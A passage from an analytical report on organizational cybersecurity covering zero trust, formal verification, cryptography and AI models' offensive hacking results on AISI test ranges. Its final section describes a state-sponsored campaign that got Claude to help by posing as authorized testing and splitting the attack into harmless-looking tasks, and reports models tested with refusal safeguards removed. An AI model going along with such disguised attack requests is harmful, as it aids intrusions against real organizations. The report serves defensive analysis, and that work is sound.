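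Segmentation doesn't protect the six applications themselves. The thief can read the company's invoices, and perhaps change a supplier's bank details, just as the accountant could. Rose and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that an attacker with a human resources employee's login and laptop may still get into the staff database. In the earlier inequality, zero trust lowers *l* a lot when the attacker wants something the account's owner doesn't need for daily work, but hardly at all when the owner does need it.

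### Origins and government deadlines

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, introduced the term "zero trust" in reports in 2010, but the idea was older. Rose and colleagues credit the Jericho Forum and the Pentagon's "black core" plan, which moved the focus of security from the perimeter to individual transactions. Google showed that a very large company could work this way when it built BeyondCorp after Operation Aurora. BeyondCorp lets employees use internal applications over the ordinary internet. Access depends on the person and the device, whether or not they are on the office network.

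The US government made zero trust compulsory for its agencies after SolarWinds. Executive Order 14028 (12 May 2021) required them to plan for it, and the White House budget office's memorandum M-22-09 (26 January 2022) set goals for them to meet by the end of fiscal 2024. The Department of the Air Force's strategy, *DAF Zero Trust*, cites both and lists "Assume Breach" among its guiding principles.

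Civilian agencies are still working on their zero trust plans, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026). As of August 2026, only five of 22 had fully followed the planning guidance that GAO checked. Several, including the Department of Energy, had not fully identified the people and programs that use their systems, and a policy engine can't check a request properly without that information. The Department of Homeland Security had not fully recorded its progress on its most important systems, using a scale that its own agency CISA devised. Officials cited shortages of staff and money, among other reasons. GAO assessed plans, so we can't tell from its findings how an intruder would fare at any of these agencies.

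The Department of Defense (DoD) set itself a later deadline, the end of fiscal 2027, for its unclassified and secret networks to reach a "target level" of 91 outcomes, which DefenseScoop describes as minimum security requirements. Another 61 outcomes make up an advanced level, due by fiscal 2032 according to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*.

In February 2025 the department's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. The strategy was 27 months old, and the components would have to work about five times faster to finish in the remaining 31 months. Planning and buying take up the early years, so later progress could be faster. In September 2025 the trade site MeriTalk reported that Randy Resnick, who ran the Pentagon's zero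 trust office, said the components would need "every bit" of the 24 months they had left. Also in 2025, GAO found that four of the Pentagon's 24 major business IT programmes had no plan for meeting the deadline.

The deadline still stood in November 2026, according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026). That month the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity system. Less than a year remained, which was late to be choosing what DISA called "the critical first layer" of the whole design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*).

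### Cloudflare's intruder

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that sells zero-trust products, has published an unusually detailed account of an intruder on its own network. In October 2023 an attacker broke into the support system of Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and stole some customers' credentials. CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach* reports that Cloudflare noticed the breach and told Okta. On 20 October, according to TechTarget, Cloudflare announced that it had contained the attack. But it had failed to replace four of the thousands of stolen credentials (an access token and three accounts for software) because staff wrongly believed they were no longer in use.

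Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that on 14 November the attacker, probably working for a state, began looking for systems that the credentials would open. The attacker tried and failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta system and its customer dashboard, but used one account to enter a cloud environment with no access to customer data or to Cloudflare's global network. On 15 November the attacker used the token to get through Cloudflare's gateway, then used one of the software accounts to get into the company's wiki and bug database. The attacker also created a fake employee account as a backup way in, and on 22 November installed a remote-control program on the server.

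The attacker read 202 wiki pages and 36 bug reports, and viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 source code repositories. Most of this material was about how Cloudflare runs and secures its network. The attacker also tried to get into other systems, including a server in a São Paulo data centre that had not yet opened, but failed. Cloudflare found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data, encryption keys or the global network. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, which found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

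The attacker probably chose to read so little. The stolen software account had administrator rights over the bug database, so only the barriers between systems held.

Cloudflare took nine days to notice the intruder. On 23 November the attacker added the software account to an administrators' group, and an automatic alert followed within two minutes. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert but took nearly 20 hours to remove the remote-control program. The company then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, reinstalled every machine in its global network and sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers, who found nothing wrong with it. Although the intruder had been contained, this work was Cloudflare's highest priority for over a month, because the company couldn't be sure at the time that the containment had worked.

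Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys, enforced with Cloudflare's own zero-trust tools, with limiting the intruder's movement. This is plausible, and the intruder's failed attempts support it. But Cloudflare sells those tools, and nobody can rerun the attack on a flat version of its network to see how much further the intruder would have got.

### Tests of working systems

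The best-known official test is of Flank Speed, the US Navy's unclassified Microsoft cloud service, which has more than 560,000 users according to PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for it. Purple teams, in which attackers and defenders work together and share what they find, tested it in 2023 and 2024. The second test took a month, after two months of preparation, and combined attempted break-ins with demonstrations of the service. Flank Speed met all 91 of the Pentagon's target-level requirements and 60 of the 61 advanced ones.

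This is good evidence that the Navy installed what the Pentagon had asked for, three years early, but much weaker evidence that the system can contain an intruder. PEO Digital didn't publish how many attacks the testers tried, how far any of them got or how quickly the defenders noticed. Microsoft helped test a service built on its own products, and the Pentagon office that promotes zero trust sponsored the tests. A list of completed requirements can't support Resnick's claim that the results demonstrated that zero trust works "very effectively" against the latest attacks. The Navy also built Flank Speed from scratch, while most organizations have to convert a network already in use.

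NIST has tested more designs, working with 24 collaborators to build 19 zero-trust systems from commercial products. The published results are functional demonstrations, which check whether a system admits the requests it should and refuses the others. They don't test whether a determined, skilled intruder could get around those controls.

There doesn't seem to be any published controlled comparison in which equally skilled red teams attack similar networks with and without zero trust, given the same time and starting access. Comparing the breach records of adopters and non-adopters is a poor substitute, because early adopters probably also have more money and better staff. In 2020 Rose and colleagues listed attackers' response to zero trust as a gap in knowledge, and neither the Navy's test nor NIST's demonstrations fill it.

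The evidence for individual barriers is better. A second login code kept CISA's red team out of one system in 2022, and firewalls that blocked outgoing traffic protected some SolarWinds victims. Zero trust uses many such barriers, but an organization can have them without adopting the whole design.

### Where zero trust fails, and how defenders reply

In 2024 Air Force Materiel Command described Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, as "pre-enabled" for zero-trust compliance. In November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had broken into it (carried in The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). According to one unnamed source, they used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the layer administrators use to configure the rest of the platform. Reuters couldn't establish how far the hackers had got or whether they had taken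 any data, and the Air Force wouldn't comment.

Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, reports that experts drew the lesson that zero trust is "a moving target, not an end state". That is fair, but it makes zero trust hard to prove wrong, since anyone can blame a breach on unfinished work.

If the source is right about the control plane, the hackers targeted the part of the system that sets the rules. In any zero-trust network, that part consists of the policy engine, the policy administrator and the identity provider that confirms each user's identity. An attacker who controls it can grant access to almost anything, much as Storm-0558 did with a signing key stolen from Microsoft. Rose and colleagues advise organizations to let only dedicated administrator accounts manage the access rules, and to log and audit every change to the policy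 engine and administrator, but customers can't audit the internal systems of Okta or Microsoft. Defenders can also make the gateway check the device separately, so that a forged login isn't enough to get in.

A central policy engine also makes failures more disruptive. If it works 99.9% of the time, employees can't open anything for nearly nine hours a year. Running copies in several places helps with power cuts and overloads, but the copies share any flaw in the software.

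Many intruders won't need to attack the policy engine, because they can steal a valid token. Someone who copies a token after an employee has logged in needs neither the password nor the second-factor code. Tokens can be set to expire quickly, or to work only on the device that received them. Quick expiry would have helped Cloudflare, whose attacker first tried the stolen credentials 27 days after the Okta break-in. It does much less against an intruder who controls the employee's own laptop, since the requests come from the right account on the right device. The policy engine can still refuse unusual requests, but like any other detector of unusual behaviour, it will raise false alarms.

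Software accounts are a particular weakness because a program can't press a physical security key. Rose and colleagues warn that automated agents that help manage a network may face easier login checks than people do. An attacker might steal an agent's credentials or trick it into granting access.

Some equipment can't support zero trust. An old database or an industrial controller may be unable to communicate with a gateway. Salt Typhoon worked from inside the routers that carry the network's traffic. The Pentagon's 2027 zero trust deadline doesn't cover weapons or industrial systems, and the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the zero trust office had not finished its policies for either. Aaron Bishop, the Air Force's chief information security officer, said industrial systems can't simply adopt the requirements for ordinary IT, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

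The usual answer is to write separate rules for such systems and put a gateway in front of each group. This improves on a flat network, but each gateway only creates a smaller perimeter, and an intruder who gets past it can move freely inside. The gateway may also have flaws, like the other security equipment that attackers break into with zero-days.

Access rules also go out of date as people change jobs and projects end. Suppose the pump company's 2,000 employees have six permissions each. If 2% of those 12,000 permissions become unnecessary each year and nobody removes them, about 1,200 will have accumulated after five years. Cloudflare's four forgotten credentials were a lapse of this kind. Cloudflare also found that nobody had enforced one of the access rules protecting the São Paulo server, although the attacker still failed to get in.

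Defenders can make permissions expire unless a manager renews them, and use software to find unused ones. DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, wants to go further and automate changes to the Pentagon's network settings, because he thinks people can't make them fast enough to keep up with attackers who use AI. But he said at the conference Harper covered that the Pentagon must first make its networks simpler and more alike. One automatic change on its current networks could have unforeseen knock-on effects on military operations.

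## Has any defence held against a much stronger attacker?

A few defences have held against attackers with large advantages. Lockheed Martin turned away skilled spies who had a zero-day, professional hackers failed to take over a military helicopter from inside its own computer, and ordinary encryption withstands attackers with millions of times the defender's computing power. They held for different reasons, not all of which apply to a whole organization.

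### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

Lockheed Martin makes fighter aircraft and missiles, so it is an obvious target for foreign spies. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), three of its staff, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, complained that the usual way of responding to incidents "presupposes a successful intrusion". They wanted defenders to learn from failed attacks too.

The kill chain model divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker researches the target, prepares a weapon such as an infected document, delivers it, exploits a flaw to run code, installs a foothold, opens a channel for sending it commands, and finally goes after the objective. All seven have to work, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt.

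An attacker can still try again, but Hutchins and colleagues pointed out that spies reuse their tools because new ones cost time and money. In March 2009, Lockheed received two emails, a day apart, with infected PDF files. A third arrived nearly three weeks later with a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day. Lockheed's analysts still recognized the attack because it came from the same address as the second email and would have installed the same files and contacted the same server as both earlier attacks.

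In effect, Lockheed made the attacker's attempts less independent. An attacker who changes one stage and keeps the other six gives the defender six chances to recognize the attack. The method works much less well against an attacker who can change all seven stages every time.

In May 2011, Lockheed faced a harder test from attackers using the seeds stolen from RSA. The company later said that the intruder logged in with a business partner's credentials, and that staff at first thought they were watching a new colleague. Alarms went off when the intruder began gathering data that the account's owner had no reason to want. Monitoring inside the network protected the data after the perimeter had failed.

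Few companies could afford as much monitoring as Lockheed Martin. Its slides from 2015 list 145,000 desktop computers and 1.75 billion sensor events a day, or about 12,000 per computer. The company also had about 200 terabytes of storage for complete copies of its network traffic.

Lockheed chose which incidents to describe. In April 2009, a month after the three emails, newspapers reported that spies had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter, for which Lockheed is the main contractor. The company said it knew of no breach of classified information. The successes it described are good evidence that a rich and attentive defender can sometimes beat an adversary of similar strength, but weak evidence about a much stronger one.

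### The helicopter test

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried a different approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It first had a red team of professional hackers attack Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to DARPA, the team easily reached the flight-control computer and took over the whole system.

Engineers then rebuilt the software using formal methods. They wrote exact specifications of what the software may do and proved mathematically that the code met them, with a computer checking the proofs. They started with a hobbyist's quadcopter, rewriting about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code (DARPA, 2025), and then applied the same methods to Little Bird.

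The new design relied on seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and passes messages between programs. Its developers had proved that seL4 keeps programs in separate partitions, which can communicate only through channels the engineers set up. seL4 is close to the security kernel that Karger and Schell wanted in 1974.

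The red team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt Little Bird helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team access to the partition that ran the camera, as if it had already broken into that part, and it couldn't get any further. In the last test, the team attacked while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots aboard. It failed again, and the pilots couldn't tell the difference between the new software and the old. In 2025 DARPA wrote that nobody had yet hacked the system.

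Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes an attack in which the red team put a virus on the helicopter through a USB port. The virus infected the data-logging software, then made the camera stow itself, so the helicopter had to abandon its mission. The new design put the camera's commercial software in its own partition. An intruder there could still ruin the camera, and perhaps the mission, but couldn't interfere with the flight controls.

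The partition could work without anyone noticing the intruder. In Schwartau's inequality, *P* > *D* + *R*, it makes *P* so large that slow detection and response no longer endanger the aircraft.

The red team's failure is only modest evidence by itself. A state could spend much longer than six weeks, and as Karger and Schell pointed out, failing to find holes doesn't show that there are none. The proof, by contrast, covers everything a program in the camera's partition could do, including things no tester thought of. If no sequence of instructions leads out of the partition, a cleverer attacker won't find one either.

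In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker conference, and invited people to attack it. The verified software defeated them "comprehensively", according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the scientists behind seL4 and so not a neutral judge. The conference lasts only a few days, so this result adds little to the earlier tests.

### What the proofs leave out

DARPA writes that the hackers in the camera's partition were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay there. Kathleen Fisher, who set up HACMS, concluded more modestly in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that systems built this way could be significantly more secure than current norms. Her wording is safer because a proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true.

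One assumption is that the specification rules out everything harmful. The quadcopter's autopilot accepts a command only if it is authentic and correctly formed. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this check protects only against malformed messages. If an attacker stole the operator's key and sent a correctly formed command to fly into a hillside, the autopilot would obey, even though its software met the specification.

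seL4's proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that read protected memory by exploiting the way processors speed up their work. The proofs about memory access didn't cover the kind of timing leaks those attacks used.

People can also undo the protection. seL4 enforces whatever partitions the engineers set up, so if someone adds a channel between the camera and the flight controls to make maintenance easier, seL4 will allow messages through it.

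Proofs also take a lot of work. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. At the same rate per line, a product with 50 million lines of code would need 100,000 person-years. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs should greatly reduce this work, but somebody still has to decide exactly what the product should do, and revise that with every release. HACMS avoided much of the work by leaving some software unproved and confining it to partitions where it could do little harm.

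### Why encryption can resist a much richer attacker

AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data and internet traffic, scrambles a message with a secret key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer trying a trillion keys a second would need about 5 × 10^18 years, on average, to find the right one. A million such computers would need about 5 trillion years, more than 300 times the age of the universe.

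Lengthening a cipher's key adds far more work for an attacker than for the user. A user who moves from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit one runs 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, which is about 40% more work, while an attacker who tries every key has to do 3.4 × 10^38 times as much. An attacker can cancel out a tenfold improvement in an organization's defences by making ten times as many attempts, but that doesn't work against a cipher. The user doesn't need to predict what the attacker will do, because decrypting a message is easy with the key and infeasible without it.

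Breaking a cipher is hopeless, though, only if the attacker has no better method than trying keys. The one-time pad is the only kind of cipher for which no better method can exist. The sender shifts each letter of the message by its own random amount, and the recipient uses the same list of amounts to shift the letters back. Suppose a spy intercepts the letters QRST. They could stand for HOLD, shifted by 9, 3, 7 and 16, or for FIRE, shifted by 11, 9, 1 and 15. Every four-letter word matches some list of shifts, and all lists are equally likely, so the spy can learn only the message's length from the letters, however intelligent the spy is.

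The one-time pad is seldom practical, because its key has to be as long as all the messages together, and both sides need a copy in advance and must never reuse it. Soviet officials reused keys in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read some of their messages as a result. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering, since someone who correctly guesses the message can change the encrypted text so that the recipient reads something else.

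Other ciphers rest on unproved assumptions that certain calculations are hard. The security of RSA probably depends on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the prime numbers that multiply to make a large number. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that people have studied factoring for about 350 years. That is reassuring, but it is evidence about human mathematicians, and in 2026 AI systems began finding things in cryptography that humans had missed.

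### What AI found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. These attacks targeted the underlying mathematics, unlike the flaws the model had found earlier in major cryptographic libraries, which were programmers' mistakes in the code.

The first was on HAWK, a message-signing scheme designed to resist quantum computers. NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry. For the smallest test version, the symmetry cut the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the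 recovery takes 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

The larger version, HAWK-512, was meant to offer 128 bits of security. The cryptographer JP Aumasson put the new figure at 108 bits at most and possibly as low as 81 (Aumasson, 2026, *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*). Most attackers could not break even 81-bit security, but HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process.

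The second attack was on AES-128 shortened from ten rounds to seven. It was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it still needed an impractical amount of data and didn't threaten the full cipher. Aumasson thought the model's failure to find anything stronger was perhaps more significant.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. One paper described a better quantum attack, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers supported the security of lattices. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

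More serious discoveries came to light two days later, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of findings that affected "some cryptography currently in use", though without "an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies named no method. But the NSA also issued guidance telling operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several kinds of encryption, including some that many websites use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

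In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) inferred from that guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Elliptic-curve cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and sign messages. Browsers, messaging apps and banks rely on it. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, The New York Times then reported that the flaw affects a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. Anthropic had reportedly known of the flaw since at least October.

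In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and said NIST's new standards were unaffected. They plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Outsiders can't yet tell how bad the weakness is. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that the people who know have promised secrecy. RSA seems to have survived, since the NSA still temporarily accepts it with keys of at least 3,072 bits. Bellovin, on SMBlog, took this to suggest that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

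More computing power alone would not have broken these ciphers, but a better mathematical idea could, and AI systems are now producing such ideas. Defenders can switch to a stronger method once they know about a weakness, but switching doesn't protect messages an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later.

A sound cipher also gives little protection once an attacker has the key. As far as anyone has reported, none of the intruders from Operation Aurora to Salt Typhoon had to break a cipher to get in. Storm-0558, for example, got in using one of Microsoft's own keys.

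### Can a whole organization reach this standard?

AI companies are a good test because one of their most valuable secrets is a set of files. These files hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, examines how to protect them. It covers 38 distinct ways to steal or misuse weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

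The RAND report sorts attackers into five classes and matches each with a security level (SL). A company at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the first three classes.

| Level | Attackers | Upper limit for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
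| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that securing weights against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines even the top level only as security that "could plausibly thwart" operations by such attackers.

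Nobody seems to have published a rating of each AI company against these levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate because companies don't state their level, and added that some still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. In May 2025, Anthropic said that its new protections were aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers, not at sophisticated insiders or state operations directed at the company. That stated aim falls below SL4 and arguably short of full SL3.

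The top level was still a goal in 2026. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, had proposed a national effort to reach it. The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in May 2026 was only a first version. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models, without saying what level they had reached. Another RAND report, drawing on the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, recommends verifying and enforcing compliance with such standards.

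The plans for SL5 try to make the problem smaller by keeping the weights on an isolated network with very few outside connections. If the weights take up one terabyte and the only link out carries 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder with complete control of the network would still need about 116 days to send out a copy. A simple device could enforce this limit, and engineers can specify and test such a device thoroughly, much like a partition on the helicopter. But a company that serves millions of customers needs far more capacity, so it would have to protect the weights on the machines handling that traffic in some other way.

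The same approach can't protect a company's know-how. The ideas behind a model are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes 44 ways to steal them. An employee can give away some of these ideas in a short conversation, and no limit on network traffic would stop that.

### Why small components hold and organizations rarely do

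The designers of AES and seL4 could state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do. Both systems are small and change slowly, so experts have been able to examine them for years. Neither system has to determine whether a request is sensible.

The pump company can't write such a specification for itself. Its printer technician sometimes has a good reason to log in to an accountant's computer, and nobody can list all those reasons in advance. Employees come and go, and suppliers change their software every month, so even a perfect check would soon be out of date.

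The problem gets worse as a system grows. Suppose each part has a 99.9% chance of holding for a year against a strong attacker, independently of the others. If security depends on 20 such parts, the chance that they all hold is 98%, but with 5,000 parts it is less than 1%. An organization can improve its odds by making its most valuable secrets depend on only a few parts, as the helicopter's flight controls do.

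Lockheed is the best example here of a whole organization holding out, and its defence depended on its analysts recognizing each new attack in time. A proof or a strong cipher gives the defender an advantage that lasts as long as its assumptions hold and nobody gives away the key.

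## How do AI attackers perform against organizations' defences now?

The attackers in the cases discussed so far were people. By the end of 2026, AI systems had also attacked whole networks with little or no human help, both in controlled tests and in real break-ins, several of which nobody had intended.

### The Last Ones

Most of the controlled tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models before and after their release. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. The attacker starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a weak route through it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. This figure is rough, as an earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress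 on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours.

The earlier study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, allowing each run 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, while the newest, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and an attacker can raise it without any skill by spending more money. The best single run completed 22 steps.

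In April 2026, AISI reported the first complete takeover, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieved in three of ten attempts. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also solved a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

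Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would still succeed at least three more times than the older one in about one comparison in eight. But the improvement since February is too large to be due to chance. The best model then completed, on average, fewer than a third of the steps under the lower limit and half of them under the higher one.

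A 30% success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying, though on a real network each failure might alert the defenders. The Last Ones had no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organization.

AISI also has a separate collection of shorter hacking tasks. In February, it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take human experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use the collection to measure the limit of the model's ability.

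### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a much harder test on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The company's offices, administrators and researchers had separate Windows login systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network also had a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software that could block attacks automatically.

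AISI planted no weak route this time because it wanted to find out whether models could discover a way through by themselves, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. AISI told it to take administrative control of the research computers and gave it no further guidance.

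| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models are OpenAI's. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

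Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds against this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the real rate is probably higher. But all 12 attacks were on the same network, and a model that always succeeds against one network may still fail against many others.

RAND's report on protecting model weights assumes that amateurs, its weakest class of attacker, spend at most $1,000 per operation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about a sixth of that.

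AISI found that both Astra models had done original security research, which it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The builders of Zero Energy had followed much of the standard advice and had experts check the design, but the models still found a route that nobody had meant to leave. In the earlier dispute about whether break-ins come from neglect, this supports the view that a strong attacker will find another way in once the easy ones are closed, although the network was less complete than its designers intended.

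### What Zero Energy left out

A mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected internal services and the domain controllers from the start, although AISI had meant them to break into an outer layer first. They still had no login, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI accepted they had in effect begun from a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore little evidence of how well a perimeter would hold. The next version of the range will include separate runs for models starting outside the network and models starting with a foothold.

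More important for assume breach, Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. Of the terms in Schwartau's inequality, *P* > *D* + *R*, AISI therefore measured only *P*, the time the barriers held. For GPT-6.2 Astra the median was 15.4 hours, so defenders who needed that long to find and stop it would have been too late in half the runs. Mandiant's clients took a median of nine days just to notice the intruders they detected themselves in 2025. A real team might have noticed the models' experiments much sooner, and a model trying to stay hidden would probably have needed longer.

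The test range lacked some ordinary protections. AISI turned off several Windows features, including one that isolates login secrets from the rest of the computer, because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines. Intruders in most of the earlier cases relied on stolen credentials, so the absence of that feature may have helped the models a good deal. The computers also lacked updates released since the start of September, so they were at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. This is a smaller departure from real conditions, since many companies take more than 200 days to update 90% of their machines.

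Zero Energy was smaller and tidier than most company networks, with no cloud services, employees or forgotten old systems. A smaller network is easier to search, but the models had nobody to deceive with a fake invoice and fewer old accounts to take over. It's hard to say whether these differences made the attack easier or harder overall.

AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. These measures limit who can use this model for attacks, but they won't stop anyone who trains an equally capable model or steals the weights of one.

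Other conditions probably made the models look weaker than they were. The models had no internet access, and AISI thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human adviser could have improved the results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". It also concluded that the findings supported OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI puts a model in that category if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

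*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports more mixed results. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52% on challenges that tested whether it could avoid detection, against 51% for Sol. It also failed against what Irregular called fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra had solved every completed run of AISI's hardened range, so Irregular and AISI evidently meant different things by "hardened".

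The evasion score is the more useful finding for defenders. An intruder with a 52% chance of escaping notice at each of five independent steps would get through all five unseen 4% of the time. A score on a set of puzzles isn't the same as a chance of getting past a real security team, but on Irregular's tests the models were improving much faster at breaking in than at hiding.

### Spies and criminals

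In November 2025, a year before the Zero Energy results, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report describes how a group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical makers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as authorized security testing and splitting it into small, harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only at a few decision points.

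The attackers got into a small number of the roughly 30 targets, though Anthropic didn't say exactly how many. Even an approximate count of targets is rare for a real espionage campaign, and this one suggests a success rate well below half. Claude's mistakes also held the attackers back. It sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret it had found.

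Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025 because the attackers were running the model on its servers. It closed their accounts as it found them and warned the victims. Such monitoring adds a layer of detection that victims of human hackers don't have, but it works only while attackers use a model hosted by a provider. If a spy service runs an open model on its own machines, no provider can see the attack.

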